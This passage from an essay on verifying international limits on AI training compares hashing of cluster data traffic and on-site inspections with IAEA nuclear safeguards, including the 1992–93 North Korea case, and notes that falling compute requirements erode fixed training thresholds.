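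By the time inspectors have done all this, the operator may have deleted the evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to calculate hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. After an alarm, an auditor could demand the data from the relevant hours, and a secure facility would compare it with the hashes and check it against the rules. The operator would have to keep the original data, because nobody can recover it from a hash. The system is meant to stop a company from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it doesn't directly record what the chips computed.

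If the operator can't explain an alarm, inspectors would need to visit the site and examine the code, logs and saved weights on the machines involved. They could then also determine which model the company trained and on what data, which can't be determined from telemetry.

### Anomalies under nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, calls an unusual observation an anomaly if it might indicate diversion or prevents inspectors from ruling it out. At a large plant, the measured and declared amounts of material rarely match exactly, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors respond to a discrepancy by asking questions and taking new measurements before anyone accuses the state of cheating.

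In 1992, the IAEA's samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than the one time it had declared. The agency asked for explanations and, in February 1993, requested a special inspection of two sites suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused. In April, the agency's board declared the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The samples raised the suspicion, but the board's decision also depended on North Korea's false declaration and its refusal to let inspectors investigate.

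Computing leaves much less evidence behind than nuclear work does. Traces of plutonium can last for decades, so nuclear inspectors can return and measure again. A finished training run may leave only files, which the operator can copy elsewhere and delete. AI inspectors would therefore depend more on records that someone secured during the run.

Nuclear inspectors also have a stable measure of how much material matters. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. A limit on training computation has a similar role, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the amount needed falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after three years to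 cover the same capabilities.
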